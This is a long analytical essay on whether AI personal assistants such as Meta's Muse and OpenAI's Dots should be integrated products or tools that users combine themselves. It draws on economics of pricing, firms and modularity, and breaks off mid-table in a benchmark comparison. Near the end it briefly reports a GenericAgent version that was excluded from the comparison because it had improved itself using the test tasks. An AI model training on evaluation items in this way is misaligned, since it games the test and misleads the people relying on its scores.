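Earlier assistants were not good enough. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, recalls Apple's Knowledge Navigator video and Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana, and blames technology that worked in a demonstration or two and failed nearly everywhere else. Muse has a better reputation. Axios (2026) reported at the launch, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, that Meta developed the model and the agent and runs the cloud machine. In October Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, found it impressive that Muse was so good without a truly leading model behind it. Careful tuning or a well-designed interface could explain that.

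OpenAI's explanation of Dots emphasises the interface. Alexander Embiricos, who leads its business products team, said in October that people could already get much of what Dots does from Codex, the company's coding agent, though with more effort. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*, reports him as saying that the work was largely about how OpenAI presents the technology and how it feels to use. The team found that people understood the agent more easily when it appeared as one continuous conversation. Codex also comes from OpenAI, so this does not prove that parts from different companies would work as well, which only experiments can settle.

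Apple is a difficult case for the integrators because designing its own chips, devices and operating systems did not make up for its weakness in AI models. It announced a much more capable Siri in June 2024 but postponed the main features in March 2025. In January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini would underlie its next models. Siegler considers the resulting Siri AI better than the old Siri but no match for Muse or Dots.

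A single assistant also has to do jobs that place conflicting demands on its design. In an April 2025 essay, *Why a unified chat assistant is hard*, Benson lists five: a neutral source of answers, a companion tuned for empathy, a researcher that searches the user's documents, a helper inside one app, and a bot that runs long workflows. The companion has to collect personal details that the neutral source doesn't need. The researcher has to be slow and thorough, while people expect conversation to be quick. Benson concludes that a platform company would have to start with one kind of assistant, add models for the others, and find a way to switch between them.

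OpenAI did roughly that. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's chat tab and work mode used separate models in October. The company now wants to hide the switching. In an interview that 董 reported in *“重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”，市场还未理解这三大趋势*, Sottiaux joked that users practically needed a doctorate in model selection, and said the two modes would merge. He also urged developers to plan for AI about ten times better within a year. If progress is close to that fast, agents may soon be good enough for errands like moving a meeting, and Christensen's reason for integration will weaken first for the everyday tasks that companies advertise most.

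### An assistant that sees everything together

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks after the user bought one. The assistant notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. It may need an emailed receipt for the model, original price and purchase date, and the shop's website for the new price and the policy. A price tracker that cannot read the receipt or a mail program that does not watch prices would miss the refund.

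Meta and Apple give similar examples. Meta's agent can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and account for friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. When Apple announced its new Siri features in 2024, an executive imagined asking Siri whether a meeting moved to late afternoon would make him miss his daughter's play. The answer depends on his calendar, his daughter's message about the play and the traffic.

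Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried Dots on real office work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newton's agent helped with a document for an insurance broker by finding a lease and checking budget files and city websites. It also turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule.

In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo expects the assistant to have more actions to take each time a user connects a new data stream. The gain could grow faster than the number of sources, because useful discoveries often come from combining two of them, such as receipts and current prices. Two sources make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. Most pairs will be useless, but a person with separate tools has to spot the useful ones without help.

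Simo makes a similar case to businesses in her plan for 2026, *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. She thinks companies need a shared foundation for deploying and managing agents more than they need many products that each solve one problem. She also promises easy connections to AI companies other than OpenAI.

These examples require one program with access to many sources, but one company does not have to own those sources. OpenAI depends heavily on other companies' data. In October it added connections to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, and it relies on another company, Linq, to carry text messages between users and their Dots. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), a marketing manager at Zapier describes tracing contacts with customers across a sales database, email and other tools to find where follow-ups failed.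 An OpenClaw user can in principle grant the same permissions and give the same information to a model of their choice.

A company has a stronger advantage when outsiders cannot reach its data. Social Media Today reports that Muse connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. A rival would need access to the saved video to produce the shopping list, and Meta controls that access. In such cases, users benefit from Muse partly because Meta withholds data from its competitors.

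An integrated company can still make the connections easier to set up and keep one memory across all of them. A Dot has the same memory and plugins whether the user texts it or opens the ChatGPT app. But an assistant with broad access also holds a fuller record of a person's life, and the surveillance problem that Kapoor and colleagues describe begins with that record. Meta promises not to share users' conversations with Muse, or the data on their cloud machines, with its advertising systems. Users who do not want their interactions to train Meta's models have to opt out.

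### The blank page

A person who opens an empty spreadsheet or chat window has to think of something to do with it. In *AI, tools and transformation*, the independent analyst Benedict Evans argues that people in Silicon Valley underestimate this difficulty because they build tools for a living. An excellent divorce lawyer thinks all day about cases and clients, and has no reason to imagine better software for searching documents. Evans concludes that making code cheaper does not help much, because the hard part is realising that a tool is needed and working out what it should do.

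Evans doubts that many people notice unplanned uses for a feature, as Morozov did when he began his language app. This is a serious objection to the hopes of Morozov and of Litt and colleagues. Evans writes that large companies gave all their staff Copilot or another chatbot, and that a small number use it a lot while many hardly use it at all. He gives no figures, but he compares this with giving everyone a PC and the Lotus spreadsheet in 1983.

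Evans, however, sees a chatbot as another blank page where people improvise, like Excel or email, and is not arguing for one universal assistant. Once a task becomes frequent and important, a company needs security, audits and someone responsible for maintenance, so it buys dedicated software. A firm that hires thousands of graduates a year has a specialised hiring system, while a firm that hires ten uses email and a shared spreadsheet. A small team inside the large firm may also use a spreadsheet because the official system is too rigid. Evans expects AI to move some tasks from general tools into dedicated software and others the opposite way.

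In *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, Siegler (2026) sees the same danger in the new agents. If a product can do everything, people may not know where to start and so may not use it at all. The companies' answer is to have the agent make the first suggestion. Simo presents ChatGPT's Pulse feature, an earlier step in this direction, as help for people who do not think to ask or do not know how. Siegler agrees that agents that act first may get people started, but says they will need to be useful repeatedly, for instance by saving money, to keep people using them.

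An agent that acts unprompted has to run in the background and have lasting access to the user's accounts. A large company can set this up for a user in a few minutes, but some other suppliers can too. Siegler attributes much of the early enthusiasm for Instinct, a startup's agent, to its unusual sign-up process and its readiness to act unprompted. The same qualities brought complaints about security and trust.

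In *Users Don't Need More Tools*, Vitaly Friedman, who writes about interface design, agrees that people do not want to move between many applications, but he does not want them to spend their days in back-and-forth chat either. He prefers "quiet AI", small helpers inside the programs people already have. In a folder for a passport renewal, for example, the user states the folder's purpose once, and the system gathers the documents, fills in what it can of the form and points out what is missing. Its permissions are limited to that folder unless the user extends them. This gives people a result without much setup, and no single assistant has to see everything.

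Suggestions from the agent also weaken the freedom that Storm and Morozov value. Storm's wanderer finds a purpose by handling the stone, but an agent that acts first supplies the purpose itself. How the company makes money therefore matters. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta would earn more if Muse suggested buying a new television than if it suggested keeping the old one. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to prefer the purchase, although OpenAI now earns money from advertising as well as subscriptions. None of this is evidence that Muse's suggestions are biased.

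### One price or several

Integration can also lower prices, for a reason the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838. He imagined one company controlling all the copper and another all the zinc, with both selling to brass makers. Copper and zinc are complements here, as a model and a harness are in an AI agent. Two monopolists who set their prices separately will charge more in total than a single owner of both metals would.

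Suppose the most anyone would pay for a complete assistant is 1, which could stand for $100 a month. At a total price P, the share of possible customers who buy is Q = 1 − P. For simplicity, assume that neither of its two parts costs anything to supply. A single seller of both parts earns P(1 − P), which is highest when P = 1/2, so it charges $50 a month and half of them buy.

Now suppose one monopolist sells the model at price p₁ and another sells the harness at p₂. The model seller earns p₁(1 − p₁ − p₂) and does best with p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2. Likewise, the harness seller does best with p₂ = (1 − p₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each charges 1/3. The customer then pays 2/3, or about $67, and only a third of possible customers buy. The sellers lose too, because their joint revenue falls from 1/4 to 2/9.

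They end up there because a seller who raises its price keeps the whole increase but bears only part of the loss when customers leave, since those customers also stop buying the other seller's part. If both sellers start at 1/4 and only the model seller moves to 3/8, its revenue rises from 0.125 to about 0.141, while the harness seller's falls from 0.125 to about 0.094.

The problem gets worse with more sellers. Each of n monopolists earns the most when its own price equals 1 − P, the share of customers who still buy at the total price P. Adding up the n prices gives P = n(1 − P), so P = n/(n + 1).

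| Monopolists | Total price | Share who buy | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 |

Morozov's language app depends on three paid services. If none of them had a substitute, he could expect to pay 3/4 for the set, compared with 1/2 if one company owned all three.

However, the result requires market power in every layer. If the harness is free, the model seller sets the only price, 1/2, so the customer pays the same as for the bundle. If competition drives the price of both parts down to their cost, which is zero in this example, the bundle costs more than the parts. The n in the formula therefore counts only layers with a monopolist, however many parts the product has. OpenClaw, its memory files and MCP are all free, and several companies sell models or give them away. Cournot's effect is therefore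 unlikely to add much to what OpenClaw's users pay, unless connected services start charging for access.

Separate companies can also reduce the problem by contract. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that since September, OpenAI has let some subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps, starting with about fifteen partners. The user pays OpenAI once, and the app's maker does not have to buy model access and resell it at a markup, though it can still charge for the app.

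The prices of the new agents are not a clean test of Cournot's theory. Muse is free for most uses, and on 2 December OpenAI brought Dots to its cheaper Plus plan. But if Meta takes a cut of each purchase, shops may pass some of it on in their prices, and users would then pay for Muse when they shop.

### What integration does to newcomers

Suppose a small company makes a harness worth $5 a month more to users than an integrated company's own. If it can rent the integrated company's model on fair terms, it can charge for that improvement. If the model works only inside the integrated assistant, the small company has to use another one. If the best alternative model is worth $8 a month less to users, the small company's complete product is worth $3 a month less than the integrated one, even though its harness is better.

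Integration can also discourage newcomers from trying to compete, as Jay Pil Choi and Christodoulos Stefanadis argued in *Tying, Investment, and the Dynamic Leverage Theory* (2001). Suppose a newcomer has an even chance of developing a competitive model and a separate even chance of developing a competitive harness. It succeeds half the time if it needs only one of them, but only a quarter of the time if it needs both, and it then has to pay for two projects.

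An integrated company does not always gain by shutting others out. In Cournot's example, a model monopolist earns 1/4 when the harness is free, the same as a seller of both parts would. It should welcome good, cheap harnesses from outsiders, because they make its model worth more. Economists of the Chicago school used this reasoning to doubt that firms combine products to exclude rivals. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman replied in 2002 that a complementary product may later become a threat. Web browsers made Windows more useful, for example, but a browser that could run applications might have made Windows easier to replace. Model suppliers have a similar reason to worry about OpenClaw, whose users can change models with one command.

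OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits both theories. It wants outsiders to build plugins for ChatGPT, which has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Sottiaux has promised the makers of popular plugins a share of revenue. Plugins give small companies access to customers they could hardly reach otherwise. But OpenAI decides which plugins to recommend, and Sottiaux said it would stop recommending those with poor quality or user retention. OpenAI offers no such help to companies that want to replace ChatGPT's harness.

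Newcomers also have to compete with the incumbents' distribution. Meta can promote Muse to the billions of people who use its other products, and the app was still first in Apple's App Store a month after its launch. Apple installs Siri AI on nearly all its devices, so even a weaker assistant reaches users before they look for an alternative. Even so, two agent startups, Instinct and Town, quickly reached valuations of more than a billion dollars. Siegler has suggested that Apple might buy Instinct.

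## The objection that both kinds need capital and organisation

Some critics of the design argument say that OpenClaw and Muse users have only chosen different arrangements of the top layers of one industry, and that the companies that own the lower layers can set terms for both. They conclude that anyone who wants to change who holds power must begin with money, ownership and political organisation. Several people who replied to Morozov's essay in Boston Review took some version of this view, and none of them was defending the large AI companies.

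### Money and ownership in the Boston Review forum

Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes on technology, finance and labour, put the most emphasis on money. Venture capitalists put billions into AI startups in 2023, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon outspent them two to one. In 2024 those three companies and Meta spent $106 billion expanding their AI infrastructure, by Ongweso's figures. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the four companies planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for this year.

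Ongweso's remedies are all financial, and none depends on how the parts of an assistant fit together. One is to tax gains from inflated startup valuations more heavily, because a highly valued company can use its investors' money to undercut competitors and then lobby for favourable rules, as Uber did. Another is to stop pension funds from investing in venture capital. The US government relaxed the rule on this in 1979, and the venture industry grew from $100–200 million in the 1970s to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s. A third is the law professor Saule Omarova's proposed National Investment Authority, a public investor that would take ownership stakes in public projects. Ongweso would even consider seizing computing infrastructure.

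Brian Eno worries less about the technology than about who owns it and what they want to do with it. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, go further and argue that a few dominant companies shaped the field itself. Since AlexNet, an influential 2012 paper on image recognition, researchers have treated more data and computing power as the main route to better AI, and those companies control most of both. Myers West and Kak therefore expect little from offering affected communities "a seat at the table" or a small allowance of computing time. Their argument applies even to people who can switch models with one command, because most of the models available come from companies with the same idea of progress.

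Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, gave the most useful reply on collective organisation. His example is the screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 and won its members the right to decide how to use AI in their own writing for the three years of the contract. The writers owned no models or data centres, but they gained some control over a technology that others had paid for. Merchant adds that this union is unusually strong, and that illustrators and copywriters, who often work freelance, have nothing comparable.

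Other contributors agreed that politics matters but drew different lessons. Wendy Liu argued that any AI system carries the values of whoever pays for it, so a sales bot pushes extra purchases to make its owner money. Terry Winograd warned that government control might be no better than corporate control, given today's governments. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, was more hopeful about public institutions. Tang recalled that J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, used defence money to fund early computer science departments and the network that grew into the internet. In 1979 Licklider foresaw that corporate monopolies would take over if the government abandoned networking.

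Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders disagreed with Morozov's complaint that someone had fenced off the stonefield and charged for entry. They pointed out that building and running models costs money, so charging a fee is not wrong in itself. They objected instead that a handful of companies decide in secret, and for their own benefit, what data to use, which values a model should have and what questions it may answer.

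Morozov conceded much of this in his closing reply, but the concession did little to weaken his argument because his essay had already put politics before technology. He called reforms of funding, workers' power and infrastructure important. He wrote that without a radical political project, technology's potential remains "unrealized and unrealizable", and he agreed with Winograd that it is hard to say what such a project would be today. He outlines a national or regional programme of noncapitalist development, along the lines of Latin American experiments of the early 1970s.

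Morozov did not concede that public or local ownership would be enough. Tang had praised India Stack, a set of publicly funded digital systems that brought payments and public services to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts. Morozov thinks it mainly helps Indian capitalists avoid paying Silicon Valley. He has in mind a "non-AI project", which would use some of AI's technologies alongside other cultural resources. That might need less capital than a leading model, but he does not say who would pay for it.

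### What openness leaves in place

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the objection more precise in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They grant that openness can provide transparency and the freedom to reuse a system and build on it. They then divide a large AI system into models, data, human labour, development frameworks and computing power. A company that publishes a model's parameters gives away only one of these. Outsiders still lack the chips, and the money to pay the many people who label data and rate a model's answers. Even the free frameworks that developers use to build models came from large companies, PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

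An OpenClaw user can adapt Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, but Meta decides whether the model will have a successor. Schneier and Sanders said the same of Meta's earlier Llama models.

Meta cannot, however, take back a model that people have already downloaded, or raise its price. Users can fall back on their copy if a paid supplier treats them badly, and this can restrain the supplier even if few people ever use the copy.

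### From capital to control

The objection is that the choice between an integrated assistant and tools that users combine themselves does not settle who holds power, because either way base models need a large amount of capital, and standards, maintenance and security need organisations that last.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because the argument also assumes that whoever supplies a costly part can dictate terms to the people who need it. A bakery needs electricity, and a power station costs far more than a bakery. Yet the electricity company does not choose the bread or take the bakery's profits, as long as it has competitors or a regulator caps its prices. An unregulated monopoly with an equally expensive power station could take much of the profit.

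A supplier's hold on a user depends on how much better its model is than the next best and how hard it is to switch, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model is worth $30 a month to someone, the next best model is worth $27, and both sell at the same price. If switching models takes an OpenClaw user effort worth $2 a month, the better model's supplier can raise its price by up to $5 before this user leaves. In an integrated assistant, changing the model means changing the whole product and losing the stored context. If that loss is worth $15 a month, the company can raise its price by up to $18. The $13 difference comes from the design, and the cost of training the model doesn't affect either figure.

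If there is no second model, the only supplier can charge both users up to the full $30 each, because their only alternative is doing without one. User-composed tools therefore protect people only when they can switch to another model.

The need for capital limits the number of suppliers. Suppose keeping a model up to date costs $2 billion a year, and all users together pay $5 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. At most two suppliers can then cover their costs, and two may compete less than ten would. This is the strongest link between the objection's first premise and its conclusion, but governments and donors can weaken it. They could pay for a third model without recovering the cost from users. A regulator could also require the two suppliers to serve everyone on equal terms, similar to the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose.

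Competition would not resolve every complaint in the forum. If all suppliers earn money from advertising, or train their models on similar data for similar ends, a user who switches suppliers may find the same slant. Eno and Liu worry about this more than about prices. A choice of suppliers helps only if some have different aims, which is a reason to want public or nonprofit suppliers even when there are several commercial ones.

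The objection refutes the view that a good design is enough, but it doesn't prove that design makes no difference. The same change in design can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on who supplies the expensive parts and on what terms.

### Why firms exist, and when people manage without them

The second premise, about organisation, raises an old question in economics. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why so many people work under managers if, as in the textbook account, prices coordinate everyone's work without anyone in charge. He answered that using prices has a cost, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economic thinkers, notes that Coase called these "marketing costs". Economists now call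 them transaction costs. Management has costs too, so a firm stops growing when organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result from outside.

A person who assembles an assistant bears such costs without pay, because they have to compare models, read the terms, judge whether a stranger's connector is trustworthy and work out which part failed. If this takes each user twenty hours, ten thousand users will spend 200,000 hours. A small company could choose and test one good combination and sell it to all ten thousand for much less than their time is worth. Coase's theory therefore predicts that firms will form around user-composed tools. But these firms would not have to own the model, the mailbox or the memory files, and shared formats such as MCP make it cheaper for them to buy parts from others.

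Some large projects are organised without managers or prices. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm* (2001), Yochai Benkler set out to explain how thousands of people had produced free software that competed with the products of the richest companies. He called the method peer production, in which people choose their own tasks and contribute to something that nobody owns. By Coase's reasoning, peer production should appear wherever it costs less than both a market and a firm.

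Benkler thought the main advantage of peer production was information. People know what they can do and want to do on a given evening, and wages and job descriptions don't capture this. His example is NASA's clickworkers, tens of thousands of volunteers who marked craters on pictures of Mars. An employer would probably never discover that someone on a production line would happily spend fifteen minutes a week on this. Firms also limit who can work on what. The best person to improve a program may work for a company that has no access to it, and Benkler argued that two firms would produce more if the staff of both could use all of their combined resources.

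He named three conditions. The work must be modular, so that people can work on parts independently. The parts must be small enough to attract people who have little time or only a mild interest. And somebody must be able to combine the parts cheaply. When many people share the work, each needs less motivation to contribute. A project that needs 60,000 hours takes two hours from each of 30,000 people, and many will give two hours for fun or to build a reputation. If only sixty people share it, each must give a thousand hours, and most of them would want a salary.

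Benkler thought combining the parts was the harder problem and described four ways to do it. Volunteers can do it, software can do it automatically, the group can rely on social norms such as peer review, or it can bring back a little hierarchy or paid work just for this. NASA's project had several people mark the same craters and averaged their answers.

This argument assumed that the necessary equipment was cheap. In 2001 a contributor to Linux needed a computer and an internet connection. Benkler expected peer production to spread because equipment for producing information was getting cheaper, and he made no claim about ordinary physical goods. The layers of an AI assistant differ greatly in how well they meet his conditions.

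| Work | Can people divide it into small parts? | How hard is it to combine the parts? | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing skills and connectors | Yes | Easy where a shared format exists | An ordinary computer |
| Maintaining a harness | Partly | Harder, because maintainers have to review every change | An ordinary computer |
| Keeping add-ons secure | Partly, since anyone can report a fault | Hard, because a single malicious part can do serious damage | An ordinary computer |
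| Training a large base model | Labelling and testing, yes; the main training run, hardly | Hard | Thousands of specialised chips |

Peer production suits skills and connectors well. Someone who knows the odd booking system of a local clinic may be the best person to write its connector, and no AI company would think of hiring them. Security is more difficult than Benkler's examples suggest. Averaging volunteers' answers corrects honest mistakes about craters, but it does not help against an attacker who uploads one password-stealing add-on among a thousand harmless ones. Somebody has to check each add-on quickly and keep doing so for years, and volunteers who choose their own tasks may not choose that one. The premise about standing organisations therefore looks right for security.

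Training a large model fails Benkler's test mainly because of the equipment, which is consistent with the objection's first premise. But in one of Benkler's own examples, IBM committed a billion dollars to supporting Linux and the Apache web server without acquiring the right to shut others out of either. Widder and colleagues would reply that large companies have often turned free software to their own advantage. IBM certainly expected to gain, but a company that profits from a shared product has less power than one that can withdraw it.

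### Firms that know more than they make

Modular parts that are designed to fit together may still fail as a product. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied the control systems of aircraft engines, which engine makers assemble partly from components that other companies produce. They found that firms need to know more than their own production requires, so an engine maker that buys a component still needs to understand the technology behind it.

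They gave two reasons. The technologies in a product advance at different speeds, so a new component may not suit the older ones around it. The parts of a complex product also affect one another in ways nobody can predict from each part's specification. An engine maker has to understand the electronics well enough to say what it wants, test what it receives and fit it into the engine.

AI assistants have both problems. Models change every few months, while a calendar connector may stay the same for years. A new model may interpret the connector's description differently and start booking meetings in the wrong time zone, although both parts still follow the standard. Somebody has to notice this, find the cause and know which part to fix. Testing every combination in advance is impossible, because ten models, five harnesses and fifty connectors allow 2,500 combinations even if each user adds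 only one connector. An organisation can realistically test a short list of combinations and tell users which ones it has tested, but this already limits the freedom to combine any parts they like.

The example of the engine makers also counts against the case for full integration. These firms bought components from a loose network of suppliers, and Brusoni and colleagues argue that this gave them the benefits of both specialisation and integration. An assistant may need one organisation that understands every layer, but that organisation need not own them all.

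A systems integrator may still gain power. Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, described systems integrators as the organisations that set up an industry's network of participants and lead it technically and organisationally. Whoever decides which combinations count as tested can favour some suppliers over others, even without owning any chips. For tools that users combine themselves, the integrator could be a company such as Nvidia, whose NemoClaw puts together a ready-made version of OpenClaw, or a foundation like the one that now oversees MCP. A foundation might be more neutral, depending on who pays its staff and sits on its board.

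Aircraft engines are an extreme comparison, because a failure can kill people and an airline cannot restart an engine in flight as casually as a user restarts a program. People may accept a little more unreliability in an assistant that moves meetings, though they are less likely to accept it in one that pays bills.

### Who else could pay and organise

The forum's most discussed reply is public funding. Schneier and Sanders want democratic governments and civil society groups to build models as basic infrastructure. BigScience, a research collaboration, used publicly funded computers to build BLOOM, a language model it released in 2022 with freely licensed data and code. Its successor in spirit, BigCode, makes models for programming. Singapore's government built SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. These cases show that public bodies can produce and release models. Schneier and Sanders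 do not claim that any of them matched the best commercial models, and building one model is much cheaper than keeping up with the leaders year after year.

Myers West and Kak expect public programmes to disappoint for a different reason. They argue that the industry's benchmarks now define what counts as progress, so a government that wants a respectable model ends up competing with companies on scale or justifying the expense as a defence project. Their AI Now Institute adds that companies hold so much of the equipment and expertise that public spending almost inevitably becomes revenue for them. It cites the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers computing power, in which AI companies take part.

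That is a good reason to watch the contracts, but here too, the company that supplies the means to build something need not control it. A city that pays a private builder for a library still owns it and decides who may enter. Likewise, a government that rents chips from Microsoft to train a model can publish the model for everyone. The government will depend on Microsoft again when it wants the next model, and that dependence would shrink only if there were several companies to rent from or if the state owned the machines.

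Public control also raises Winograd's question of whether governments deserve the power. One answer is to keep ministers from deciding how the money is spent. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* sets out Aaron Benanav's proposal for investment boards in each sector, made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. The boards would divide funds among competing proposals from firms, judging them by their social results and costs without expecting a financial return. Morozov has criticised the framework. It would require reorganising the economy far beyond AI, so it cannot help anyone choosing an assistant in the next few years.

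Cooperatives could start smaller. A million members who each paid $10 a month would bring in $120 million a year, enough to employ 400 engineers at $300,000 each. Those engineers could review add-ons, test combinations and maintain a harness, which would meet much of the need for standing organisations. The largest companies spend far more than that on computing, so the cooperative would probably rent its models or use free ones. It could still bargain on behalf of all its members and threaten to move them to another supplier, which no single user can do.

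Donors have already paid for some of this work. Kapoor and colleagues cite AI2, a nonprofit institute that publishes its models with their code and training data, whereas some companies release only the parameters. They also say AI2's models are less capable than the leading ones. A donor can be patient and ask for no revenue, but can also lose interest. An assistant that depends on one foundation could lose support if the foundation changes strategy, much like an assistant that depends on one company.

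The most optimistic reply is that AI itself will make organising easier. Acting together against a platform often takes too much effort, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents loyal to their users could do some of the coordinating. An agent might find other users who want the same change and collect their agreement, or move them together to a new supplier. AI can also write and repair connectors, as it wrote Morozov's app, and help maintainers review contributions. In Benkler's terms, this would make the parts smaller and easier to combine, so volunteers could take on work that now needs a firm.

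Coase identified the difficulty with this kind of argument in 1937, writing about the telephone. He pointed out that most inventions reduce both the cost of managing a firm and the cost of using the market, and that firms shrink only if the cost of using the market falls by more. Google, too, can use AI to write connectors, coordinate its staff and test a thousand combinations overnight. AI also burdens volunteer maintainers, because strangers can use it to send them far more code than before, some of it useless or malicious. If the volunteers review that code with an agent that runs on a rented model, they need less organisation but depend more on somebody else's capital. An open-weight model on their own machines would avoid that dependence, but it would have to be good enough to catch what an attacker with a better model has hidden.

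## Whether combined tools work as well as one product

If tools from separate suppliers worked much worse together than a single product, most people would have little reason to choose them, whatever they thought of the large AI companies. Older theory suggests that systems made of separate parts improve faster but can fail when the parts interfere with one another. Researchers have begun to test this on AI agents, mostly with programming tasks and rarely with ordinary users.

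### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who helped program the General Problem Solver, used a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain the advantage of building in parts. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so Hora loses only the small piece in hand when the phone rings.

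Suppose either watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in one run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora finishes a sub-assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 times in 100. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counted only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, and most attempts reach all ten.

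An agent that plans a holiday in one long run is like Tempus if a failure at the fortieth step makes it start over. An agent that saves a finished list of hotels before it looks at flights loses much less work. But Tasks in Gemini can save its work in stages just as OpenClaw can, so the parable supports using stable parts whether a company or the user chooses them.

### What it is worth to try several versions

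Dividing a system into modules also makes experiments more valuable. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, drawn from their book *Design Rules*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) treated each module as an option, because a designer can try new versions and keep only the best. They approximated the value of a modular system by adding up the option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of making it modular.

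Suppose the quality of new designs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a company tries k complete designs and keeps the best, it can expect to beat the average by σQ(k), where Q(k) is the expected best of k draws from a standard normal distribution. With three designs, the expected gain is about 0.85σ.

Now split the product into j independent modules that contribute equally to the variation. Variances add up, so each module has variance σ²/j and standard deviation σ/√j. Keeping the best of k versions of one module gains σQ(k)/√j, and doing this for all j modules gains

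V = j × σQ(k)/√j = σ√j Q(k), less the costs of interfaces and testing.

Nine modules, with three versions of each, therefore triple the value of experimenting, from 0.85σ to about 2.54σ. A company that could only redesign the whole product would need more than a hundred attempts to do as well.

Interface penalties limit how many modules a product can usefully be split into. If each module adds a penalty of 0.1σ, the best number of modules with three tries each is about 18. If the penalty doubles, the best number falls to between four and five. A shared standard, or anything else that reduces the penalty, therefore allows a much finer division.

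A company that controls all nine modules can get these gains too, but users who choose for themselves add variety. *Design Rules*, in a passage quoted by the internet engineer Mark Nottingham, distinguishes systems in which a few agents decide how to adapt from those in which many independent agents do. A company picks the version that suits its customers as a whole, while a translator and a plumber choosing for themselves can each pick a different one. However, the company can compare versions across millions of errands, and one person who tries three models on a handful of emails may pick the one that did best by chance.

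### When the parts interfere with one another

The formula assumes that the best version of one module stays the best whichever versions of the others are used. If so, nine modules with three versions each require 27 tests; otherwise, a designer may have to test up to 19,683 complete combinations.

Real products are usually somewhere in between. Simon's term for them is "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly inside a module and only weakly across its boundary. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a computer simulation to study what happens when designers draw the boundaries in the wrong places. They represented a product as a list of yes-or-no decisions, some of which affect the value of others. In each round, each module's team tried changing one decision and kept the change if its own module improved.

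In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, too many modules did more harm than too few. With too few, improvement was slow, and firms could settle on an inferior design early. With too many, each team's improvement disturbed the work of other teams, which changed their own modules in response, and in extreme cases the product as a whole stopped improving.

Up to 500 people worked in separate groups on Intel's Itanium chip. When a manager first put the modules together in 1996, they did not fit on a piece of silicon that Intel could make economically. Later, when engineers sped up slow signals in some modules, they disrupted the timing of others. Intel controlled the entire chip, so having a single owner does not guarantee that a product will be divided into modules well.

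Small faults can also accumulate without any such conflict. The earlier ten-step task succeeds 60 per cent of the time because each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), the same formula as for Tempus's watches. If separate tools require two extra translation steps that each work 98 per cent of the time, the success rate falls to about 57.5 per cent. Checking can more than make up for this modest loss. If the harness detects every failed step and retries it once, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the original ten-step task about 97.5 per cent. Detecting failures is the difficult part, because a harness can detect that a calendar didn't open but may not detect that it booked a meeting in the wrong week.

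### The same model in different harnesses

The most obvious way people mix suppliers is to run one company's base model in someone else's harness. If the two parts are nearly independent, a good harness should work well with almost any model. Researchers test this by having agents fix real bugs in open-source programs, then running automated tests on the fixes. They keep the model fixed and change the harness, as users can also do.

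Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran seven harnesses, including OpenClaw, with three models on 350 such faults, three times each. Only six can be compared fairly, because the seventh was a version of GenericAgent that had improved itself using the test tasks.

| Harness | Solved with GLM 5.1 | Solved with Qwen 3.6-flash | Solved with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Cost of 350 tasks with the DeepSeek model |
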